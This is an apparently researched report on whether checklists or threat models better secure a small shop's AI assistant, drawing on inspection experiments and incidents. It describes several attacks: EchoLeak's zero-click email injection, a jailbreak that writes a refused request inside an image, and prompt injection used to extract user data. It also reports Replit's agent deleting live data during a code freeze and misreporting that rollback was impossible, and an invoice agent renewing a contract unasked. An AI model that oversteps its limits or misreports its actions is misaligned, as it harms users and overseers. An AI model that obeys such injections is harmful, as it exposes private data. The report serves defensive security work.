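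The owner should be one named person, since two people who share a task can each assume that the other has done it. The owner doesn't have to run the test, and for the refund code it is better if the other engineer does. The owner should also write down the residual risk. For instance, anyone who can read a customer's email can still get her order details.

### Did we do a good job?

Hernan and colleagues admit that nobody has a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Shostack's question began as a mechanical check of whether the team has drawn a diagram, found some threats, recorded them as tasks and completed those tasks. The shop can do this in ten minutes. It should also confirm that every flow across a trust boundary has at least one entry, and that the diagram matches the software as it runs today rather than the original design.

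These checks can't reveal a threat that nobody thought of, so the shop also needs a reviewer who wasn't part of the discussion. Zunger advises reviewers to read the safety plan and ask whether it covers everything that might go wrong, including surprises, and whether the proposed solutions make sense. The head of support could do this in an hour without knowing STRIDE.

Shostack later added the question of whether the people who did the work would do it again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto instead has teams ask whether they did a "good enough" job, which suits beginners who might otherwise give up. Shostack accepts this but thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as whether the team has fewer emergencies and less work to redo. The shop could reasonably ask whether the work is good enough before the first release, when it needs to know whether it can stop, and look at long-term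 results after six months, when it will have incidents and complaints to learn from.

### Time, skill and who is in the room

At five minutes each, the 61 STRIDE questions would take the shop about five hours. The company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied isn't large, but its system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 interactors. The same count gives 166 questions, which would take about 14 hours, not including time to consider accidents or fix anything. According to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, controls also require extra development work, slow down responses, and take up staff time for reading logs and approving actions.

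Shostack argues that a company shouldn't count repairs as a cost of threat modelling, just as most companies don't count fixing bugs as a cost of testing. This is fair accounting, since the faults were there anyway and cost less to fix before release. But the company still has to budget money and time for the repairs. If it sets aside one day for the discussion and none for the repairs, it will release the product with known faults.

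Skill is harder to obtain than time, and even Shostack's two-day course on AI systems isn't meant for beginners. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven members of the company's development team what would make the methods practical, they wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their task-tracking software. The team members had only read a report on the results, not applied the methods themselves, so they may have underestimated the difficulty.

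Threat modelling also has no natural end. Hernan and colleagues tell teams to repeat the process until they are "comfortable" with the threats that remain, but teams become comfortable sooner when they are tired. Dealing with every threat to every component doesn't prove that the whole system is secure either, because new threats appear when components work together. The shop could decide before it starts when it will stop, for example once it has discussed every flow and a further hour has turned up no risk above £100 a month and none that could ruin the shop.

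The threats a team finds also depend on who takes part. Hernan and colleagues point out that people who simply discuss what could go wrong are limited by what they know and what they happen to remember that day. Zunger describes how a problem can also be missed because the security team thinks it is a privacy problem, the privacy team thinks it is a security problem, and neither deals with it. A firm with two engineers has no such teams, but its customer service staff could tell the engineers that couples often share an email address. If a woman shares one with the husband she is planning to leave, the new rule that matches customers by email address would show him her orders, including the address of the flat where her new furniture was delivered.

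## Which method finds more problems in experiments?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how many problems teams miss when some prepare an AI product with a checklist and others prepare the same product with a threat model. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on ordinary software, in which researchers gave many people the same system and compared their findings. On balance, these experiments favour giving people a procedure over giving them a list of questions, though several replications found no difference. They also suggest that the shop's engineers will probably miss more than half of the problems whichever method they choose.

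### Reading with a list and without one

In the 1990s, many software companies checked their documents by *inspection*. Several people read a document separately, noted its faults, and then met to combine their notes. Readers often used a checklist, and *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested whether checklists helped.

Their readers were 48 graduate students in teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, and they had planted none of them. Students had two hours to read each document and up to two more for the meeting. The teams used three methods:

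- *Ad hoc* readers received a description of the kinds of fault that a specification can contain, and no other help.
- Checklist readers also received questions taken from industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- *Scenario* readers each received a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, and each member of the team had a different class.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Averaging the results that they list for each team gives these shares of the known faults:

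| Readers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals | 26% | 16% | 38% |

The checklist did not help either group find more faults than ad hoc reading. Students did slightly worse with it, though the difference could be due to chance. Professionals also did worse, by a statistically significant margin, perhaps because the list distracted them from faults they would have noticed on their own. But this finding is tentative, because there were only six professional teams and they used the checklist in just four inspections.

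The students with scenarios found more of the faults their procedures were designed to uncover than the other students did, and about as many of the rest. Their success is surprising because their procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, so they might have missed more of the others.

Porter and his colleagues made the scenarios by replacing the checklist's questions with procedures for answering them, so the experiment is better evidence about how to write a checklist than about whether threat modelling works better. For example, a typical checklist question is "Are refunds handled correctly?" With a scenario, the engineer would follow one refund from the customer's email to the payment service and write down every point at which the order number could change. The scenario teams also divided the work between them, which the other teams did not, so we can't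 tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the procedures and how much from the division of labour.

The meetings produced no net gain in faults found. Professional teams found 5.0% of the faults for the first time at the meeting, but failed to report another 6.7% that somebody had noted while reading. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked readers out of some of these faults and that readers forgot others. The shop's engineers can guard against this with little effort if each writes a list before they talk and deletes an entry only when they can say why it is wrong.

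### Replications that disagree

*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, used the same two specifications but got different results. It found no evidence that scenarios worked better than a checklist or ad hoc reading. The readers were 30 students in Bari, Italy.

*Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) describes two further experiments. At Strathclyde in Scotland, 50 students found more faults with scenarios than with a checklist in the cruise control document, but not in the water level document. At Linköping in Sweden, 24 students found no more faults with scenarios in either document.

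A statistical analysis by Hayes in 1999 combined these results with the two American ones and found that they differed too much to reflect a single effect. Hayes offered two possible reasons: the American readers knew the specifications' notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars. The second is hard to reconcile with the Strathclyde result, where Scottish students benefited from scenarios on the cruise control document itself. The first is more plausible, though nobody could test it with the available data. If it is right, a detailed procedure helps people who can already read the material, and the shop's engineers should both understand their data flow diagram before they start asking questions about it.

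A related technique, *perspective-based reading*, has a better record, but only against ad hoc reading. Each person reads as a user, a designer or a tester and builds something from the document, such as a set of test cases. Readers using it found more faults than ad hoc readers in experiments at NASA (25 people in two runs), Kaiserslautern (51) and Maryland (66). At NASA, individual readers found more faults with it in general documents, such as a specification for a cash machine, but not significantly more in NASA's own documents.

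The technique is based on the idea that readers in different roles find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students at Lund, ten in each role, and found no significant difference in which faults the three groups found. If the technique works, it may be because readers have to do something with the document, not just read it. The result is a reason to doubt that the shop will find more problems by having one engineer play an attacker and the other a customer. The head of support may still find different problems, because she knows things about customers that an engineer playing one does not.

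All of these readers worked on finished documents whose faults the researchers had largely counted beforehand. The shop's refund code, system prompt and diagram are somewhat similar, because an engineer can find faults in them by reading. But no reading method will reveal how the model will respond to an instruction in a courier's note, so the shop has to run the assistant to find out.

### How much does a threat model miss?

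In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well people use STRIDE, the method with six categories of threat. They observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system that newspapers use to publish online, working from about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of known threats. The students had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners had no more than two hours.

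Two security experts marked the results by two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of reported threats that are correct.
- *Recall* is the share of the threats that exist which the team reported.

Average precision was 81%, so the students reported few false threats, but recall was only 36%. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with some security controls already in place and drew much larger diagrams. Their precision was 76% and their recall 31%, and they found half a threat an hour.

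Suppose the shop's two engineers spend five hours together on their 61 questions and perform like the students in the first two years. In those ten person-hours they would list about 22 threats, of which 18 would be correct. If those 18 are 36% of the total, there are 50 threats and the engineers have missed 32. They may miss fewer, because the shop's system is smaller and they know it better than any student could. But a list of 18 correct threats would look thorough to almost any reader.

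Teams' results varied widely around the averages. The best team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while the worst found 8 and overlooked 52. Spending longer on the work didn't reliably help. Teams that rated the search for threats as more difficult tended to find more, and most students thought the method was fairly easy but didn't realise how much they had missed. A team that finishes quickly and feels confident may therefore have missed many threats.

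The low recall counts against checklists too, although it is usually held only against threat modelling. The experts recorded a threat as overlooked if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system, and did not appear in the team's report. Scandariato and colleagues call this catalogue a "checklist". The students had it to consult and still overlooked almost two-thirds of the threats that applied. The researchers found no particular threat that everyone forgot, and had the impression that the number of entries, 20 for denial of service alone, overwhelmed the teams.

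The marking also gave no credit for original thought, which is supposed to be the main advantage of threat modelling over a list. A threat had to match an entry in the catalogue to count as correct. The catalogue is older than today's language models, so a student who thought of something like prompt injection could have had it marked as an error. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how thoroughly people work through known threats, but very little about whether they can find new ones.

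One result hints that the method changes what people notice. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams listed what the system needed to control who could do what. All four left out how it would confirm a user's identity, although their instructions had asked for this. After using STRIDE, they proposed measures such as ending idle sessions and watching for repeated password guesses. However, no team took a second look without STRIDE, and a second look alone may help a lot.

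The study had no comparison group, so it can't rank STRIDE against another method. A later experiment, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), found similar figures for one version of STRIDE, but the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

Experiments that compare threat modelling methods have a different weakness. Scandariato and colleagues describe one by Opdahl and Sindre, in which 63 students tried two techniques. Attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it, seemed to produce more threats than misuse cases, which describe how somebody could abuse each function. But nobody checked whether the threats were correct, and a method that encourages people to write down anything at all would also produce more threats.

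### Two hours at New York City's Cyber Command

Employees have to fit threat modelling around other work, whereas students do it for a grade, with a lecturer and a deadline. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) reports 21 challenges in adopting threat modelling, identified in a case study of five software projects at one company. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies have examined how organisations use threat modelling.

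The most useful exception is *The Battle for New York*, a study of the office that defends New York City's government against cyber attacks. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of the office's staff. Each person took a one-hour class, practising on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an invented online shop, and then spent an hour applying the method to their own job.

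The method, called Center of Gravity, comes from military planning. Staff first state their objective and find the one asset everything else depends on. They list what that asset does, what it needs, and how an attack or accident could make each of those things fail. Then they plan a defence. At the shop, the central asset might be the order database, because the assistant can't answer a customer or check a refund without it.

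The 25 people produced 147 different plans, and 64% of these, almost four per person, were new to the office. Over the next 120 days, the plans the office put into practice blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three weaknesses in public web servers. After a month, 20 of the 25 people were still using the method in their daily work without a reminder.

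Before the study, the office had relied mainly on bought security products that met city and industry guidelines. The study is therefore the best field evidence that an organisation can follow a baseline and still have gaps that its own staff could find in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence for threat modelling in particular. The researchers had no comparison group because they were working inside a live operation, and an hour with a good checklist might also have produced new plans. The figure of 541 also doesn't show how many of those attempts the older defences would have stopped anyway.

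The staff were also professional network defenders. The shop's engineers could copy the format, which takes two hours per person, but they shouldn't expect the same results.

### Can a catalogue stand in for an expert?

The shop has no security specialist, so it would like to know whether a good list could make up for that. *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) came closest to testing this. Professionals in air traffic management carried out a security risk assessment. Participants without security expertise used a catalogue of threats and controls, either general or specific to air traffic. Security experts used the same method without a catalogue.

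The non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as the experts did. Non-experts needed a catalogue to find threats but had trouble navigating it, especially when it was long and general. Experts valued it as a shared vocabulary and as a way to check that they hadn't forgotten anything.

This is encouraging for the shop, and it fits the evidence from the publishing system, where a long catalogue seems to have overwhelmed the students. A short list about refunds and customer emails should help two engineers more than OWASP's 191 requirements. But the groups were small, so a real difference between them could have gone undetected. To credit the catalogue, we would also need to know how well similar non-experts do without it. And quality was judged only on the threats people wrote down, so it doesn't account for the ones they missed.

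Air traffic management is also an old, closely regulated field whose specialists have had decades to learn what belongs in a catalogue, while lists for AI products are much newer. A novice using a poor catalogue might write well-worded threats but miss the important one, and nothing in the study suggests otherwise.

Everyone in the experiment followed the same risk assessment method, and the catalogue was an aid to it, so the experiment doesn't really compare a list with a threat model. The comparison it does make may be more useful to a small firm, which can easily keep a list beside its diagram but can't easily hire an expert.

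### Studies of AI products

Researchers have so far produced more methods for AI products than tests of those methods. The comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is one of the few that used a real product, and in it the method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection. The researchers applied the methods themselves, so their comparison is better evidence of what the methods contain than of what a company's own staff would find with them.

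Nagaraja and Bahsi demonstrate their method on a representative healthcare assistant. They diagram the attacks that could lead to unsafe medical guidance, leaked records or a loss of service, score how easy each step would be, and recalculate the scores after adding defences. They conclude that many threats pass through a few shared points, where a defence would help most.

That conclusion is plausible, and the shop's refund code is one such point. But the scores rest partly on assumptions, because some attacks on language models are missing from the public records of known weaknesses. The improvement from adding a defence is also only calculated, since nobody attacked a working assistant before and after the change to check whether the score predicted anything. Nobody else used the method to check whether they would draw the same attacks, either.

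Moia and colleagues reviewed 198 works that propose attacks on language-model systems or defences against them, selected from more than 2,000 search results. They sorted the threats by severity and by the kind of product each one affects. A review like this can show a team which attacks researchers have already described, but not how many of them the team would recognise in its own product. An experiment that measured this could use the review as part of its answer key.

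Both works focus on attackers. There is even less evidence about accidental failures, such as sending a refund to the wrong J. Patel. STPA and HAZOP give engineers sensible questions, but a worked example by someone who already knows the method can't show how often a beginner would find the fault.

### Threat models written by a language model

The shop's engineers could also describe their product to a chatbot and get a professional-looking threat model in a few minutes. *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports what happened when students on one of Adam Shostack's courses tried this.

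One student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times. One run produced 20 threats and another produced 44. If the entries were equally detailed, at least one of those lists missed threats or included padding. To tell which list was better, or to calculate an error rate, someone would need an agreed set of real threats to check the lists against, as the experts had for the newspaper system.

Some students received about 50 pages or more from the chatbot, and nobody wanted to review them. Asking for a short list or supplying an example of the desired output reduced the length and the number of invented risk tables. Some students who did review the output said that before the course they would have accepted it as a good threat model. This is worrying because the people most tempted to use a chatbot are the least able to judge its answer.

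These are a trainer's observations from a course that he sells, and the students used whatever models they had at the time. Newer models may well produce better and more consistent lists, but someone would still have to check them. Reviewing 44 threats at five minutes each takes 3 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of the time the shop had set aside for its own discussion.

Shostack's *Threat Modeling Intensive Using LLMs*, a three-day course, is open only to people with threat modelling experience. It teaches them to compare the output of different AI systems and to look for invented facts and weak recommendations. The blog reports that, in general, bigger tasks give less reliable results. This suggests that the shop's engineers could make their own list first, and then ask the model about one flow at a time, such as what an instruction hidden in a courier's note might achieve. They would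 have only a handful of suggestions to check against the code, and the model's list couldn't discourage them from thinking of their own.

### The missing trial

To answer the question properly, a trial would give every team a copy of the same working assistant, including its code, system prompt and a test shop with invented customers. Researchers would randomly assign the teams to four groups: one using a checklist, one making a threat model, one dividing its time between the two, and one preparing for release however it liked. The last group is essential because readers without a checklist did at least as well as readers with one in the inspection experiments.

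Each team would have one working day to learn its method, apply it and fix the problems it found. The people who wrote the checklist must not have seen the assistant. Otherwise they could list its faults, and the trial would test their threat model instead of the checklist.

The faults should include accidents as well as attacks. The answer key would list every reproducible fault that the teams or independent specialists found. Teams would then get credit for finding faults that no catalogue contains, which was not possible in the STRIDE study.

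The harm that remains after each team's repairs is a better measure than the number of entries on its list, which would still reward long lists. Researchers who didn't know which method each team had used would test every repaired version with the same simulated customers and attackers, then count the wrong refunds, disclosed addresses and false answers. They should also count honest customers who were refused, because otherwise an assistant that never refunds anybody would appear safest.

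The trial would have to be large, because teams differ so much. In the first two years of the STRIDE study, recall had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If results in the new trial varied as widely, and one method really found 15 points more of the faults than another, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require, for each method,

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 15² ≈ 44 teams.

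A trial with four groups of 44 two-engineer teams would take 352 people and about 2,800 hours of work. That is far too large for a university course, but a large technology company or a government could run it. Detecting a difference of 25 points would take only 16 teams per method, so a smaller trial could at least show whether one method is much better than the others.

A simulated shop can't reproduce everything that real customers do. An organisation that releases dozens of similar assistants could go further by randomly assigning a method to each product team and following the products for six months after release. Serious failures would probably be too rare to compare. If 20 assistants each handle 10,000 conversations a month and leak data once in every 100,000, they would together have about 12 leaks in six months, and a split of 4 to 8 between two methods could easily be luck. The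 researchers would learn more from frequent, smaller failures, such as wrong answers about returns and refunds that an employee had to stop.

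## What do real incidents show about each method?

Until someone runs such a trial, incidents are the main evidence of how AI products fail in ordinary use. Failures at McDonald's hiring platform, the coding company Replit and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance all involved missing controls that would have been on a general checklist. Finding the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, however, would have required tracing how an outsider's email could reach private files.

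### A password of 123456

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through the McHire website. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai that collects their contact details and preferred shifts. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site after seeing complaints about the bot's nonsensical answers.

Their own account, ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, says they first tried prompt injection, which failed, apparently because Olivia could only choose from prepared replies. They then noticed a sign-in link for Paradox.ai's staff, entered "123456" as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. That access led them to a second flaw in how the site handled applicants' records. Each record had a number, and the site returned any record a signed-in user requested without checking that the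 user was allowed to see it. Their own test application was numbered about 64 million, and requesting a lower number returned a stranger's name and contact details.

The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems. The company said that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing applicants' information and that no other outsider had used the account.

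Almost any security checklist includes changing default passwords and closing unused accounts. The second flaw is harder to catch with a list. An engineer could tick "users see only their own data" in good faith, without knowing that one function did not enforce the rule. To find the flaw, somebody had to sign in as one restaurant and request the record of another restaurant's applicant. A data flow diagram would have helped by showing which functions return applicants' records and so need that test.

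Paradox.ai already had checklists and people checking them, but a checklist item about passwords protects only the accounts that somebody remembers to check. In February 2019, the company announced that it had passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (Krebs on Security, 2025). It also paid for yearly penetration tests, which missed the account that nobody had used since 2019. Paradox.ai said that at the time of the audit it didn't hold its contractors to the standards it followed internally. McDonald's said that it held suppliers to high data protection standards, according to Communications of the ACM.

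The case also shows the risk of threat models that concentrate on the AI. Olivia was the one part that withstood the researchers, so a team that had spent its week on attacks against Olivia would have missed the weaknesses elsewhere.

### An email that needed no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee an email with instructions that could make Copilot pass private information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. They reported this flaw, EchoLeak, in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*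 reported no evidence of malicious use, so EchoLeak was a near miss.

The missing control was a barrier between text from strangers and the company's private data, or between that data and the outside world. A checklist could have named the general risk. Willison (2025) points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. But an item labelled "prompt injection" would not have shown Microsoft's engineers the attack's route. To find it, they had to trace an outsider's text into the search results, through the model and out again.

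Threat modelling might still have missed the flaw. Microsoft created STRIDE and has far more security expertise than most companies, yet the flaw reached customers. If Microsoft's engineers had done no better than the students who analysed the newspaper system, they would probably have overlooked it.

Willison describes the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. This is short enough to put on a checklist, so other teams can use the analysis without repeating it. The shop's assistant has all three, because it reads order records, receives emails from strangers and sends replies. It needs the records and the emails, but the engineers can restrict how it sends data out. Their rule of replying only to the address stored with the order already does much of this.

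### The agent that deleted live data

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for software businesses, was several days into an experiment with it. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted data from his live database. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't roll the database back. He recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reports.

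In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation. Replit also began separating the database the agent works on from the one customers use, and developed a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing the code.

Software teams kept test data and live data separate long before language models existed, so a standard checklist would have included the missing control. The freeze could not replace that control because it was only an instruction to the model. No attacker took part, so a threat model limited to attackers would have missed the problem. STPA would have had a good chance of finding it, since analysts using the method ask when each command, such as "delete", would create a hazard.

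The wrong advice about recovery is less likely to be on anyone's list. Lemkin might have given up on data that he could still restore. To list this risk, a team would have to realise that people may ask the tool that caused an accident how to repair the damage. The shop should therefore keep its instructions for a Saturday emergency where staff can read them without asking the assistant.

### Binance's own AI tool

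On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own report, and other accounts add details:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets went looking for an AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advertisement, according to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*. He installed a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
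2. In September, a false recruiter approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After the interviews he downloaded a "coding test" to his work computer. It contained malware, which Binance's security software didn't detect.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of two wallet engineers. On one they found a token, a kind of digital key, that allowed its holder to deploy software, as EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports.
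4. Nine days later, they ran a script against the service that authorises transfers. The transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process, and the first five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the new element was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He called the other steps conventional, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, and said none of them required a model. Segal sells security software, so he has an interest in how companies see such attacks, but Binance's report supports his description of the steps.

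A general list would have included two of the missing controls, narrow permissions and a ban on running strangers' code on work computers. Segal recommends running such code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer the user can delete afterwards. The AI tools' role is harder to foresee from a list. Someone had to ask what a thief could do with them from an employee's hijacked computer. A company might never ask this about its internal tools, because it doesn't release them to customers and may not put them through its release checks. OWASP's verification standard does cover internal tools, at its lowest level.

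Segal also points out that an employee who suspects a job interview has infected his computer may not report it, because he would have to admit that he was looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, which costs nothing and would fit easily on a checklist.

The theft is also a reason for the shop's engineers to recheck where their refund rules are enforced. The rules are in the shop's own code, so a thief who copied the payment service's key from an engineer's laptop could issue refunds directly and bypass them all. A daily limit set in the payment service, if it allows one, would still apply.

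### The advantage of hindsight

Judging which method would have prevented an incident is much easier after reading about it, so both methods get too much credit in hindsight. The checklist item "limit permissions" is broad enough to cover almost any failure, so it is not surprising that it seems to cover both the Replit and Binance incidents. Threat modelling benefits too, because anyone can draw an attacker's path after the attack.

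To judge a checklist more fairly, we can ask whether an item, as written before the incident, would have failed the product the day before. Replit's agent might have passed "The agent has only the access it needs", because a coding agent needs a database, but it would have failed "The agent cannot change the live database". To test threat modelling fairly, we could give the original design to engineers who had never heard of the incident and count how many found the problem.

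Four famous cases also aren't enough to estimate what share of failures are simple. Journalists like to report failures such as a password of 123456, and researchers can find one in an afternoon, while a subtle flaw may stay hidden for years. Break-ins that good passwords prevent also go unreported.

### A hundred products at Microsoft

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, which had covered over 100 of the company's products and models by October 2024. It reports that simple attacks often work as well as advanced ones, and sometimes better, but gives no count of how often simple failures mattered.

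"Advanced attacks" here means methods that use a model's internal numbers to calculate which input will produce the output the attacker wants. These methods take a lot of computing and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Attacks that take much less effort can also work. For example, one model that read both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same kind of request was written in an image.

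Some weaknesses had nothing to do with the model. A video-processing product used an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to Microsoft's internal systems. The product's team updated the component and isolated it from the network. Keeping components up to date is a standard checklist item.

In another operation, the testers used prompt injection to learn which internal functions a product had, and then to make the product write a program that called them. They ran the program to extract users' private data. A checklist might name each weakness, but the testers had to understand the whole product to see that one weakness led to the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways of causing it, much as STPA does. They also test what happens to users who mean no harm, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot.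 They think harmful content that reaches such a user by accident is probably worse than the same content produced for someone who was trying to get it.

All of this is Microsoft's account of its own work, and its staff chose the examples. Red teams are hired to break in, so their results show what attackers could do, which may differ from what attackers usually try. Still, the operations covered many products that never made the news, so they are a useful check on the four incidents.

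Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, for several reasons:

- If a model has any chance at all of producing an output, a long enough prompt exists that will draw it out. Training can make this harder but can't rule it out.
- A repair can create a new weakness, so the team has to test again after each one.
- New abilities bring new kinds of harm, which existing tests don't measure.
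- Even a system that reliably followed a set of rules would need changes, because people change their minds about the rules.

They therefore aim to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose a dishonest customer spends two hours finding wording that makes a shop's assistant refund her £50 automatically. She has made £25 an hour, and the next refund might take her only five minutes. If the code limits each customer to one automatic refund a year, she has to order under a new name every time, and the fraud soon stops being worth the effort.

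Their conclusion is persuasive for a whole product but too pessimistic about some individual failures. The shop can write code that never sends more than £50 without an employee's approval, test it thoroughly and leave it alone until the surrounding system changes. But it has to keep working on the accuracy of the assistant's answers.

### Do basic controls reduce harm?

The best-known figures on basic controls come from Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the British government introduced in 2014. To earn it, an organisation needs five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on users' access, and protection against malware. Secure settings include changing default passwords and removing unneeded accounts, both of which Paradox.ai failed to do. Organisations answer questions about themselves for the basic certificate, and a more expensive version adds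 a technical audit.

Researchers at Lancaster University examined about 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet with ready-made tools. They judged that the scheme's controls would block or limit almost all attacks using these weaknesses on small firms' networks. This is good evidence that the list contains the right items for common attacks, but the result depends on firms applying the controls properly, which they may not do.

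Insurance claims come closer to measuring actual harm. The British government says that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance.

Most firms choose to join the scheme, although some government contracts require it, and careful firms are probably more likely to apply. Suppose this difference in carefulness explains the whole gap and the certificate has no effect. If every certified firm is careful and half of the uncertified firms are equally careful, the careful firms would make claims at a rate of 0.8% a year. For uncertified firms to average 10%, the careless half would need a rate of 19.2%, 24 times as high.

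The difference is so large that the controls probably prevent some harm. But differences in firms' size, line of business or insurance terms could explain part of the gap, and the true effect may be well below 92%. A better study would offer free help with certification to a random half of the firms that wanted it and compare their losses with the other half's. The scheme covers ordinary computer security, so none of its five controls would stop the assistant from refunding the wrong J. Patel.

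The breach at the American retailer Target is often cited to show that a company can pass a checklist and still be hacked. In September 2013, Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard. That November, thieves entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, put malware on its tills and took the details of about 40 million payment cards.

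Defenders of the standard argue, correctly, that an assessment describes a company on one date and that its controls can slip afterwards, but they could use this argument to excuse the standard after any breach. A better defence is that one breach, however large, is weak evidence of how well the standard works on average. The controls required for a certificate could prevent most ordinary attacks on small firms and still fail to stop determined thieves at a company with tens of millions of customers.

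Target also had software that detected the malware and raised alarms during the attack, but staff didn't act on them in time. An operator that ignored its logs in the same way could still conform to ETSI's standard. Any alarm the shop sets for disputed refunds should also switch off automatic refunds, because nobody will be there to read it overnight.

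## How can a team use both methods before and after release?

The shop can't know whether its next failure will come from an old password or from an email that takes an unexpected route, so it needs both a checklist and a threat model. It has to decide which to do first and how much time to give each.

Published guidance already combines the two methods. The European standard is a checklist that requires a threat analysis. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) starts with threat modelling. Under its guidance, security teams trace the path from untrusted text to an action that matters and test for eight known kinds of attack and failure. It ends with a seven-item checklist, which includes a requirement to write down credible failures before giving an agent more access.

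One of the guide's examples shows how a threat model can add an item to a checklist. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, so a permissions check would allow the payment even though nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. To foresee this, someone has to think about what this particular agent might do to finish its task. The team can then add a requirement to the checklist for every later agent that an employee must approve new commitments.

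### Did you think of that?

UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, is a safety standard for self-driving vehicles that operate without human supervision. A company that follows it first writes a safety case based on its own analysis, then checks the argument against a very long list of prompts. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* mentions prompts about lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a newly paved black road. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, calls the prompts "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider".

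A company needs to do more than tick off each prompt. If the prompt is about mud on a sensor, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which now maintains the standard, the company explains how the vehicle responds, what evidence supports the explanation and what risk remains. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that companies can leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicles. Under the current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), companies should also add their own prompts.

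UL doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each company has to define "safe" in its own safety case. An independent assessor checks that the case is complete, but the assessor can be an employee of the company. A company with low standards could therefore write a complete safety case for a poor vehicle.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) contrasts UL 4600 with older practice. Carmakers tend to judge each hazard separately and call a vehicle safe if no single risk is unreasonable. UL 4600 highly recommends adding the separate risks together to judge the overall risk. The shop could easily forget to add up its own risks. If it ignores every risk that costs less than £100 a month and has twenty that cost £80 each, it is ignoring £1,600 a month, twice what it expects to lose to injected refunds.

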